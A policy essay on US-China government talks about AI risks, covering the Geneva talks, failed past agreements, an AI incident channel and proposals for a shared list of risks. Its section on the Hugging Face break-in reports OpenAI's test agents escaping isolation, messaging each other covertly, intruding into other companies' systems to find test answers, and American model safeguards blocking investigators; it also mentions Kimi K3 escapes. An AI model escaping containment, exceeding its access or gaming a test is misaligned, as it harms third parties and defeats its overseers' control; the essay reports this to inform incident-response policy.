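Xi's speech in July 2026 contained his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. IDAIS scientists had been warning Chinese officials about that danger for two years. They were mainly concerned with models that deceive or escape their developers. But an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal pointed to a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgment and power. The scientists' warnings may have helped put the phrase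 in Xi's speech, even if he meant something broader by it.

Sheehan saw something similar in September 2025, when he asked people involved in version 2.0 of China's AI safety framework why it gave more space to misuse and loss of control. They told him these risks were on the agenda, but they did not yet know what they thought about them. Experts probably have the most influence at that stage, before officials have a position to defend.

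Closer links between the tracks could help officials find such ideas sooner. The digital economy group wants formal links, and Kimmel wants officials to attend track-two meetings on the sidelines and ask the experts for what they need. The drawback of formal links is that Chinese experts would be less likely to float an unauthorised idea if their remarks went straight into an official record, and American experts might begin to worry about how a proposal would look in Congress. Kimmel's more modest suggestion, that Washington invite public comments before the talks, would avoid that problem. The US government had already asked for comments on the new US-China Board of Trade after the May summit.

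## How official talks have failed and what would prevent it

American and Chinese officials have let talks lapse, suspended them over unrelated disputes, left a crisis line unanswered, and made a promise that neither side could enforce. Talks about a list of AI risks could fail in any of these ways, and a precaution against one would do little to prevent the others.

### Geneva, May 2024

About nine officials from each government took part in the Geneva talks, according to The Japan Times (2024). The Americans came for a technical conversation. According to The Washington Post, a senior Biden administration official told reporters beforehand that they were focused on "how both sides define risk and safety". Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that Washington was also urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons.

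The American technology specialists Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center co-chaired the talks with Yang Tao, a senior Chinese diplomat, according to a readout translated by Geopolitechs. MacCarthy and Schonander say the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the delegations were mismatched.

The lists of participants only partly support them. The White House (2024) readout names five Chinese bodies besides the foreign ministry, including the internet regulator, which writes the country's main binding rules on AI. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the chip export controls that the Chinese had come to complain about. Each side therefore had people present who could have discussed the other side's subject. The bigger problem was who was in charge and what they wanted from the meeting.

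Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published a few months later, explains that Beijing put diplomats in charge because China's leaders considered international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts or company executives. The Chinese delegation resisted American attempts to separate AI risks from export controls. Many Chinese experts thought the risks were abstract or distant, while the controls were already hurting Chinese companies. From that point of view, the Chinese officials who raised chips were raising their most urgent AI problem.

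Accounts of the meeting disagree on its main subject, which suggests that it had no focused agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military uses of AI, and The Japan Times reports a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer. The White House readout mentions sustainable development but not weapons. The Chinese readout, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), refers to AI's social and economic benefits and to China's "solemn position" on American restrictions.

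Ryan Hass said on Brookings' podcast that the Geneva talks were "diplomatically unprepared" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of what they would discuss and achieve. They had had six months to compare expectations since Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the talks produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. Neither side's readout names those areas, so outsiders cannot check his account, and he has more reason than Hass to defend the meeting.

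The two governments later agreed to hold a second round, according to the headline of an earlier Geopolitechs article, but never held it under Biden. Neither readout from Geneva had named a date, so neither government had a deadline. A commentary from a Singaporean institute, RSIS (2024), warned a week after the meeting that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks, but they stopped before Trump took office.

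Better preparation would have helped, but it can be slow. Sullivan says the 2024 nuclear statement, a single sentence, took more than a year to negotiate. He says Beijing is generally sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. It also had reason to hesitate because Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, and agreeing with Washington would have put some distance between China and Russia. With a list of several AI risks, negotiators would have more wording to argue over, and the Americans may not know which of China's relationships with other countries an entry affects.

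### Three other kinds of failure

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as part of China. China responded by cutting off communication with Washington on subjects from military affairs to climate, according to USIP's *Sullivan's Beijing Mission*. Kimmel says it cut off communication on law enforcement too. He recalls two earlier crises that made the governments pull back from dialogue: NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the later collision of an American EP-3 spy plane with a Chinese jet.

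China's suspension of climate talks over Taiwan is a worrying precedent for AI. Both countries had an interest in the talks, which had nothing to do with Taiwan, and that may be why they were convenient to suspend. If Beijing sees AI talks as it once saw climate talks, as a way to support the wider relationship, it can suspend them to show displeasure even if the two countries have agreed on an agenda.

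During the 2023 Chinese spy balloon crisis, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, an emergency line between the two militaries. According to Kimmel, the Chinese military did not connect the call. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that American officials had also failed to reach their Chinese counterparts after the Belgrade bombing.

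A faster line would not have helped in either case. In War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, Sam Bresnick calls the new AI incident channel "unlikely to be useful" because China has the same trouble sharing information and communicating during crises. But two missed calls are a small sample, and Beijing was furious or embarrassed both times. Officials might behave differently over an incident that neither government had caused on purpose.

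**Agreements can fail when there is no way to enforce them.** During Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking with the intent of giving companies a competitive advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, and says neither side trusts the other to judge "intent".

To see the problem, suppose that hackers in China steal the design of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. To show a breach, Washington must prove three things:

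1. The hackers worked for the Chinese government, or it knowingly supported them.
2. They took a trade secret or other confidential business information.
3. They meant to help a Chinese company compete, rather than to learn about an engine that the US Air Force might use.

Washington could probably establish from the victim's own records that a theft had happened. Showing that China broke its promise would also require evidence of what people in the Chinese government knew and wanted. China could therefore admit the theft and still deny breaking its promise.

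An entry on AI risk could have the same weakness. If the two governments promised to stop the "malicious" use of AI, they would again argue about intent. A promise to test every new frontier model for hacking ability before its release would be easier to check, at least in part, because the developer either has a test report or does not.

### The disputes that could crowd out a list

The two governments have more disputes in 2026 than they had when they met in Geneva, and these are the ones most likely to take over a meeting about AI risks.

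| Dispute | American position | Chinese position |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Necessary for national security; tightened again in November 2026 | Opposes them and threatens countermeasures |
| Copying of American models | Six Chinese companies have run "malicious campaigns", probably with their government's knowledge | The accusation is "groundless", and Washington wants an AI "monopoly" |
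| Sanctions on Chinese AI companies | Bessent has raised the possibility | Washington applies double standards |
| Open-weight models | Encourages American ones, partly to compete with China's | Chinese companies rely on them to spread their technology, though TC260 warns of misuse |
| Restricted American models | Has limited foreign access to the strongest | They endanger Chinese information systems; a Chinese think tank has asked for access |

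The dispute over chips intensified again just before the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence, but exempted companies based in the United States. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied.

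The accusation of copying was also badly timed. Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, made it on 8 September, twelve days before the New York talks. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the six companies, and wrote that the copying had probably taken place with "Chinese government awareness". That wording is close to the 2015 phrase "knowingly support", and the claim is as hard to prove. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out that a compromise would require the two countries to agree on which kinds of distillation are improper, and then on how to gather and confirm the evidence.

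Some of the specialists who want chips kept out of the AI talks would exclude other disputes too. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels where the two governments already discuss them, and thinks the governments will never agree on subjects such as censorship. MacCarthy and Schonander would not raise Chinese access to restricted American models such as Claude Mythos. They accept that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but quote Paul Triolo's view that the idea is "politically radioactive" in Washington. Anthropic included no Chinese institution among the roughly 150 organisations that used Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems under Project Glasswing, and in June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to the model.

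They also warn against pressing China to give up open-weight models. Beijing would see the talks as a disguised attempt to hold back its companies. The demand would be awkward for Washington too, since the administration promotes American open models and Bessent said in September that the United States needs more of them, according to Boston 25 News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*.

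There are two good arguments against limiting the agenda this way. First, China may have little reason to come if the United States refuses to discuss chips and Chinese officials still think that export controls do more immediate harm than AI accidents. Second, some of the excluded disputes are partly about safety. In their earlier article for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy and Schonander themselves cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. A list that covered biological attacks but ignored open models would leave out one of the ways a terrorist might get help.

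Officials could deal with the second argument by separating the industrial policy question of whether companies should release open models from the technical problem of keeping a model's safeguards working after someone downloads it. The technical problem is unsolved, and MacCarthy and Schonander would welcome joint discussion of it. This approach does not work for chips, because the dispute there is about who may buy them.

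It may also be impossible to keep chip controls out of the presidents' talks. Fudan University researchers noted that after the Beijing summit in May, Greer said chip controls had not been a major topic, while Trump first said the issue "didn't come up" and then said it did. If the American side cannot give a consistent account of whether chips were discussed, it will struggle to persuade Beijing that they are off the agenda.

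### Would Beijing gain from talks and give up nothing?

Some American critics would rather not hold the talks. In Kimmel's summary, they argue that Beijing gives up very little by talking, while long negotiations delay changes it does not want and dialogue lets it present itself as a responsible power. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, makes a similar point about summits. In the Los Angeles Times' *A grand display for Xi reveals the limits of Trump's summitry* (2026), he says Xi uses his relationship with Trump "to shape U.S. choices and forestall future competitive actions".

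The events of November support both sides of this argument. According to American media reports, Trump put off tougher limits on chips, the kind of delay the critics have in mind. Asked on 16 November how hard to press Beijing, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Yet his administration announced the new rule on chips in third countries that same day, and Bessent told CNBC after the summit that limits on advanced chips would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). So the meeting may have softened American policy, but it did not stop it. A working group on test methods would give Washington much less reason to hold back than a meeting of presidents.

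The complaint about prestige also applies better to summits than to technical talks. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute called Xi's visit to Washington "pageantry and procrastination", and *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott, 2026) says people may remember the visit as a fatal blunder. Both criticise a lack of substance, which supports making talks more serious as much as it supports holding fewer of them.

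Supporters answer the critics mainly by pointing to what Washington could learn. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. She asked why Washington would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may well persuade a sceptical senator, but it would also give a Chinese official who read it a new reason to say as little as possible.

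Sheehan's reply would be easier to repeat in Beijing. He argues that without talks, each country's leaders will assume the other has abandoned safety to win. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials turn out to want only looser chip controls. This limits the downside of trying, but only if someone in Washington is willing to leave a dialogue that both presidents have praised.

### Does Washington use safety to contain China?

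Beijing, in turn, distrusts Washington's motives. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article accusing the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade, and Bresnick says China suspects that American talk of safety is a way "to lock it in second place". Chinese experts already held this view at the time of the Geneva talks.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. He also wrote that pacing the technology worldwide would need China's cooperation, and that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip controls. Amodei does not speak for the US government, and his aims are consistent if one thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous. But he was asking Beijing to cooperate on a slowdown while staying behind, so it was predictable that China's foreign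 ministry would respond by referring to "fearmongering".

The charge that the United States uses AI safety as a cover for containing China fits the Trump administration less well. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If he wanted to use safety as a cover, he would presumably talk about it more. His government openly restricts Chinese access to chips on national security grounds and does not need a dialogue on risk to do so.

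Some influential people in China also see value in talking. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing in September that the two countries should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI. During the week of Xi's visit, a front-page article in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, urged both countries to make good use of the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump and Xi may not resolve their AI rivalry*. American critics could reply that Beijing would say the same thing if it wanted the talks for prestige.

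No one can disprove either suspicion, but both are much stronger objections to a deal on limits than to an exchange of testing methods, which would not slow Chinese companies down or require Washington to postpone a chip rule.

### Agenda and delegations

Hass's remedy is to settle the agenda beforehand, which the two teams were already doing for the session planned for 27 November 2026. Each side could simply send the other one page, some weeks ahead, listing the risks it wants to discuss, what it means by each, and what it refuses to discuss. If one page is about biological weapons and the other about chips, officials will have time to resolve the mismatch before they meet.

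The Chinese delegation would probably object to American restrictions anyway, and the American delegation might object to copying. The organisers could give each side a few minutes at the start to state its objections for the record. Kimmel would limit the rest of the talks to one or two subjects.

Technical staff can explain a test but cannot promise to change it. Senior officials can make such promises, but in Geneva the people in charge soon turned to politics. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want both in each delegation. In July they mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Triolo commented that such seniority helps only if both sides also bring "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise". Sullivan also wants sustained talks at a senior level.

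Project Syndicate's article suggests giving regulators more chances to meet their counterparts. This might suit Beijing, because a diplomat or party official could still lead the delegation while the internet regulator's staff talked to American testers in a separate session. Defence officials may eventually have to join too, as China-US Focus suggested after the Geneva talks, if the list is to include military uses of AI.

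### What companies should do

Singer wants American officials to work closely with the leading AI developers before and during the talks, because the companies know their products best and can warn when a question about testing would expose trade secrets or national security information. He adds that officials should keep the companies' own interests in mind. A developer might, for instance, call a harmless fact about its tests a secret because it is embarrassing.

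AI companies have had little part in the talks so far. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the White House banquet for Xi in September, but the Los Angeles Times reports that industry pleas for a meaningful framework on AI "fell on deaf ears". Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at RSIS, told The Straits Times that private-sector involvement was missing from the new arrangements. He also expects companies in both countries to keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments arrange.

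Including companies in the talks would create an imbalance. American executives criticise their government's AI policy in public, and some would lobby for their own version of the list. Chinese executives have had much less freedom to speak since Beijing's crackdown on technology companies in 2021 and 2022. It would be fairer if each government consulted its own developers beforehand and brought their engineers only to sessions on test methods. Both governments would still need the companies' cooperation afterwards, because officials cannot report on tests that developers have not disclosed.

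### A schedule that survives bad months

The September 2026 texts improved on Geneva by setting a month for the next exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander would go further and schedule regular meetings, perhaps with a commitment to make contact between meetings if something urgent happens. Regular dates would make a cancellation visible and oblige the side that cancelled to explain why. They would also give officials another chance after a bad meeting, which matters if Hass is right that progress comes in jumps.

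A regular schedule would not have stopped China from suspending climate talks with the United States in 2022. The best protection against suspension may be to make some meetings so routine that cancelling them would send only a weak signal. For example, testers from both countries could hold a video call every two months about reporting formats, which Beijing might not bother to cancel. Officials could also schedule these calls away from summits, so that no one had to produce an announcement for the presidents.

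### What follows from the Treasury's lead

Bessent's role solves one problem with the Geneva talks, where the two delegations had leaders from different backgrounds. Bessent and He Lifeng are used to negotiating with each other. The economic channel may also be harder to disrupt. Neither Kimmel nor USIP mentions trade talks among those that China cut off after Pelosi's visit, and both governments lose money if trade talks stop.

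But the arrangement undermines the usual advice about chips. Kimmel says export controls belong in economic channels, which assumes that the AI talks are held elsewhere. In September the AI talks were part of the consultations on economic and trade issues, so a Chinese negotiator who wants to discuss chips can do so there. Bessent is also not a neutral chairman, because the Treasury helped to draft the latest chip curbs, according to The Straits Times, and administers most American financial sanctions, which he has suggested using against Chinese AI companies.

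Negotiators could also set AI aside for easier topics. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in Shenzhen that farm trade was simpler to advance than AI or chips, and that both sides might want to start with something easy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and as that date approaches, Bessent and He will have good reason to spend their time on tariffs and soybeans rather than AI.

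The Treasury also depends on the Commerce Department for CAISI's testers, and Bessent said in November that he was frustrated with that department's delays in restricting certain Nvidia chips. If the two departments are not getting along, the American side could have a problem similar to the one in Geneva, because the Treasury would have the authority but lack Commerce's technical knowledge.

Bessent and He Lifeng could keep the political lead and hand the list of risks to a technical group with its own heads and meeting schedule. They would approve the group's agenda and receive its results. The group could keep meeting even if the truce lapsed in January, unless one of the presidents told it to stop.

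## What an agreed list would allow diplomats to do

The two governments need agreed categories most urgently for the incident channel, because an official may have only a few hours to decide whether to call about an event. Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

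### What a warning system must specify

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that designers of any reporting system must make. They include the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, which incidents count, whether a near miss is enough, and what happens after a report. A crisis channel also needs a deadline for reports, which is not one of the seven. The table gives an invented rule for each of the main choices.

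| Choice | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Which events count | An AI agent enters a computer system in the other country without permission |
| How severe they must be | The system belongs to a hospital, bank or utility, or the developer cannot stop the agent |
| Who reports | The developer tells its own government, which tells the other |
| How soon | Within 24 hours of discovery, even if nobody knows the cause |
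| What officials may withhold | The model's design, the victim's name and details of unrepaired security flaws |

Specialists disagree most about how severe an incident would have to be to prompt a call. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would lead to far more calls, but some would come before anyone was hurt.

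The most detailed design is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote after the May summit. They define an AI incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, endangering life or property seriously enough to require "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate.

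Elmgren and Koh would make warnings voluntary and limit them to technical facts. The State Department could run the American end with help from CAISI, and the Chinese foreign ministry could run the other end with the internet regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political crises tend to disrupt military contacts first. They also note that the existing Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

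Neither government could tell the other about an incident it didn't know about, so Triolo thinks both first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start building the channel between the governments before that is fixed because it will take time.

The proposed channel would not carry complaints about attacks attributed to the other government, which would go through different channels, or arguments about who was responsible. But in the first hours of an incident, officials often do not know whether they are dealing with a criminal, a foreign spy or a malfunctioning test. If Washington suspected Beijing, it might decide that the incident was outside the channel's scope and say nothing, just when an innocent explanation would be most useful. The two governments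 could solve this by allowing inquiries as well as warnings, so that one side could describe an intrusion and ask whether the other recognised it.

### Silence and false alarms

Unclear categories can keep people from reporting a danger they have seen. OpenAI had this problem in the weeks before its agents entered Hugging Face. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

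OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a test. An American official deciding whether to call Beijing would have more reasons to wait than OpenAI's staff, who shared an employer and a language. Those reasons would include the fear of embarrassing an American company or revealing what its models can do.

The opposite danger is that officials report everything. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects public reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its monitor listed about 14,900 of them by May 2026, according to the presentation *Operationalizing AI Governance Before the Incident*. If only one in a hundred had led to a call, the channel would have carried about 150 calls, and the people answering them might have stopped treating each one as urgent.

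A severity threshold would remove most of those calls, but officials also need a rule for uncertain cases. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two governments could adopt a slower version, in which an official who cannot rule out a listed incident within a day sends a short notice marked "cause unknown" and corrects it later.

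Chan suggests starting smaller, with "selective sharing", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The two sides would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already in the news, before negotiating what each must disclose. Officials would get practice in using the channel while the stakes were low, but they would learn little about when the other side would report something that was still secret. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), two Tsinghua researchers asked for more clarity, Sun Chenghao on which incidents require notification and Zhou Bo on when one side should contact the other.

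### A standing dialogue modelled on maritime safety

Godek and Elmgren propose an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue that would surround the channel with regular meetings. It would have four jobs:

1. Develop shared definitions and classifications of AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Set procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
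4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

The first job amounts to writing a shared list of risks, and the third depends on that list. The fourth would let officials correct the list. For example, if Beijing had expected a call that never came, the two sides could find out whether the Americans had missed the event or thought it too minor to report.

A coordinating group led by appointed representatives would oversee several subgroups, which the two governments would introduce in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, on both the military and civilian sides. Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world, such as drones and uncrewed ships.

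The dialogue is modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss how to operate ships and aircraft safely near each other. The agreement dates from the late 1990s and provides for an annual working group. In 2024 the head of the American delegation called it his command's "primary means" of discussing operational safety directly with the Chinese military, according to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World.

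The agreement has lasted despite an interruption. Beijing suspended the meetings, which were supposed to be annual, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. Officers met in Honolulu in April 2024, for the first time since December 2021, according to The Washington Times (2024). They met again that November in Qingdao, China, the South China Morning Post reported.

It is harder to say whether the meetings have made anyone safer. The agreement was already in force when the EP-3 collision happened in 2001. In autumn 2023, while the talks were suspended, the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of making many risky approaches to American and allied aircraft. The meetings may have prevented other accidents, but nobody can count how many.

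The maritime talks are therefore a good model for a dialogue that can resume after a political crisis, but not for a channel that has to work during one. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies partly because of this weakness. The agreement could also require both governments to keep the emergency line open when either cancels the meetings, although neither could force the other to answer it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

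The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful case for testing these designs because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published detailed accounts. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and tried to isolate them from the internet. The agents got around the isolation, shared what they had learned, and searched other companies' systems for the test answers.

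| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents overload an internal service; it later repairs the service and resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and spread through them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
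| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and traces it to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but that the company did not know which model the system used. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, and it reported the incident to law enforcement.

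Five days later, OpenAI (2026) called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It later reported that the models had also entered a customer's application at another cloud company, Modal, and used accounts on four other services. Some agents had recognised that the group's actions were unauthorised, and a few refused to take part. In its August account, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

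Chinese technology played a small part in the response. Safeguards on American models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. The company instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own servers. Xiao writes that the model helped to contain the incident, and cites this as evidence for international cooperation. Hugging Face, however, describes using it to analyse the attack rather than to stop it. Neither government had to cooperate, because anyone can download the model.

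### Would it have been worth a call?

The break-in meets the Chinese definition of loss of control, but it meets the American one only if people were *unable* to direct or oversee the agents, rather than just failing to do so. OpenAI was not monitoring the models' reasoning during this test. The company believes its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Staff began shutting down the tests once they noticed the agents. An American official could reasonably call this a failure of supervision. Besides loss of control, a Chinese official could file the break-in under the TC260 framework's entry on agents that launch cyberattacks.

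The category also changed as the facts came in. On 16 July the incident looked like misuse by an unknown attacker, and by 21 July it was a malfunction. If the incident form had required officials to choose a category at the start, they would probably have chosen wrongly. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* recommends a definition that is "precise yet adaptable". Letting officials reclassify an incident after the first notice would be one way to achieve both.

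Whether the incident was serious enough depends on whose threshold they used:

| Threshold | Does the Hugging Face incident meet it? |
|---|---|
| A threat to national security (the American proposal of September) | Unclear, because officials have not explained the term |
| Unauthorised access by an autonomous agent in either country (Triolo) | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably not |
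| Danger to life or property that requires an urgent large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | Probably not, since the companies contained it themselves |

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, by Schwab, Gomez and colleagues, proposes designing thresholds to identify incidents that countries have to contain together. By that standard, an intrusion by one American company's models into another American company would not normally concern Beijing. But Hugging Face also distributes Chinese models, including GLM-5.2. If the agents had altered those models' files, users in both countries could have downloaded them, and Washington would have had good reason to warn Beijing.

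The national security threshold is the least helpful of these because each government decides what threatens its security. Officials could make it usable by listing examples, such as access to a power company's controls, theft of a frontier model, or an agent that its developer cannot stop. They could also decide whether a near miss counts. The Hugging Face incident did limited damage, but the same abilities could have done much more if used against a hospital.

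### How a warning could stop an accident from looking like an attack

Suppose the agents had instead entered a Chinese model-sharing platform on 11 July. Chinese investigators would have found a skilled, automated intrusion and might have traced it to American servers. They would have had no reason to suspect that it came from a test, and for more than a week OpenAI could not have told them, because it did not know either.

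Beijing could have blamed American intelligence, restricted American companies or ordered its hackers to respond. A notice on 20 July might have prevented this by explaining that an American company's agents had entered the platform during a test, that no government agency had directed them, and that the company was stopping them. It could also have helped the Chinese company recognise traces of the intrusion in its records.

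The Chinese side might not have believed it. Participants in an unofficial US-China dialogue had discussed a similar problem with military AI by 2024. An official involved told DefenseScoop (2024) that if one side's system destroyed the other's equipment or killed its people, the other would normally assume this was deliberate. To prove it was an accident, a military would need to have already worked hard on safety standards and transparency. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who realised that general principles would not be enough.

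The same applies to civilian incidents. A Chinese official who already knew how American companies isolate models during tests would more easily believe that the isolation had failed. A notice would also be more convincing if it arrived before Chinese investigators found the intrusion. In the real incident the victim went public first, and a notice to Beijing that came that late would have looked like an excuse.

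Officials would also have to decide what to leave out of a warning. The agents had used security flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Chinese hackers could have learned to use the same flaws from a full technical warning, but a vague one would have left the Chinese platform exposed. A reasonable compromise would be to send the signs of an intrusion immediately and describe the flaws once the makers have repaired them.

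### What the other uses require

The incident channel needs names, definitions and a severity threshold. Officials could do several other things with less.

| Use | Shared name | Shared definition | Common test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions against non-state actors | Enough to begin | Needed if rules apply only to certain models | Needed if a test result decides who gets access |
| Protected infrastructure | Not enough | Essential | Unnecessary |
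| A working group on one risk | Enough to begin | The group can write it | The group can develop it |
| Human control of other weapons | Enough for a political statement | Essential for military rules | Optional |
| Starting text for wider agreements | Essential | Essential for most terms | Can wait |

**Precautions against non-state actors** can begin once the two governments name the risk, because each already wants to stop terrorists and criminals on its own territory. Keeping powerful models out of their hands, the aim Bessent stated in May, would require more than naming the risk. Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A definition based on size could miss a smaller model that was unusually good at hacking. Defining frontier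 models by hacking ability would avoid that problem, but officials would then need a common test. This approach would also suit Beijing's wish for technical engagement instead of political talks, which Quartz (2026) reported in July.

Some of Xiao's proposals also need shared technical standards. For example, she suggests that the two countries make their *watermarking* systems compatible. Watermarks are hidden signals that identify AI-generated material. A Chinese bank could use an American watermark to spot a faked video call only if the bank's software could read it.

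An agreement on **protected infrastructure** would need very precise wording. If the two governments promised not to attack power grids, they would need to decide whether the promise covered a power station that supplies a naval base. They would also have to define an attack. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, a Chinese hacking group that Americans call Volt Typhoon has been "pre-positioning" in US power grids, water plants and transport systems. That means gaining access now so that it can cause damage later. Beijing could keep a promise not to attack these systems while its hackers stayed inside them, unless the promise also banned access.

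Neither promise would require the two governments to use a common AI test or agree on which attacks count as "AI-enabled", since the victim suffers the same blackout whether a person or an AI agent causes it. If they agreed to protect hospitals only from AI agents, either government could claim that a person had done the hacking.

**A working group on one risk**, of the kind Kimmel suggests, could write its own definitions. It could study how to build test environments that confine a model, a promising subject that Sheehan suggested at a Brookings event in October. The escapes of OpenAI's agents and Kimi K3 show why this matters. The two sides could discuss the general causes of such escapes without revealing how capable their newest models are. They could meet online or in a third country, which Xiao recommends because researchers worry that taking part could cause them political trouble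 or make later travel harder.

**Human control of other weapons** is hard to define. Trump and Xi could easily issue a sentence saying that people must be involved in major military decisions, and other nuclear powers could sign the 2024 nuclear statement as written, but officers would need far more detail. The CNAS (2024) report on military confidence-building recommended extending existing US-China agreements to uncrewed systems, with standard signals for communicating with them and a way to show that one is out of control.

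An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical American drone that malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. The American military might want to tell Chinese forces immediately that nobody had ordered the drone's movements. Both sides would have to know beforehand what such a signal meant and trust that the other would not use it to disguise an attack.

**A starting text for wider agreements** might be useful after a disaster. Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that crises seldom produce new forms of governance and more often activate existing ones, so it recommends preparing treaties and agreements in advance. If an engineered virus killed thousands of people, governments could begin negotiating from existing American and Chinese definitions of biological misuse. The texts would not have to include thresholds, which technical bodies could add later.

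Trump and his science adviser have both rejected global regulation, but the two governments could make the list available to others without committing to a treaty, as they did with the nuclear glossary. Critics would still worry about what the list might lead to. R Street supports crisis channels but warns that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the convention banning biological weapons also began with talks. It also warns that enforceable limits on American AI companies could help other countries catch up.

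### Where a list stops being useful

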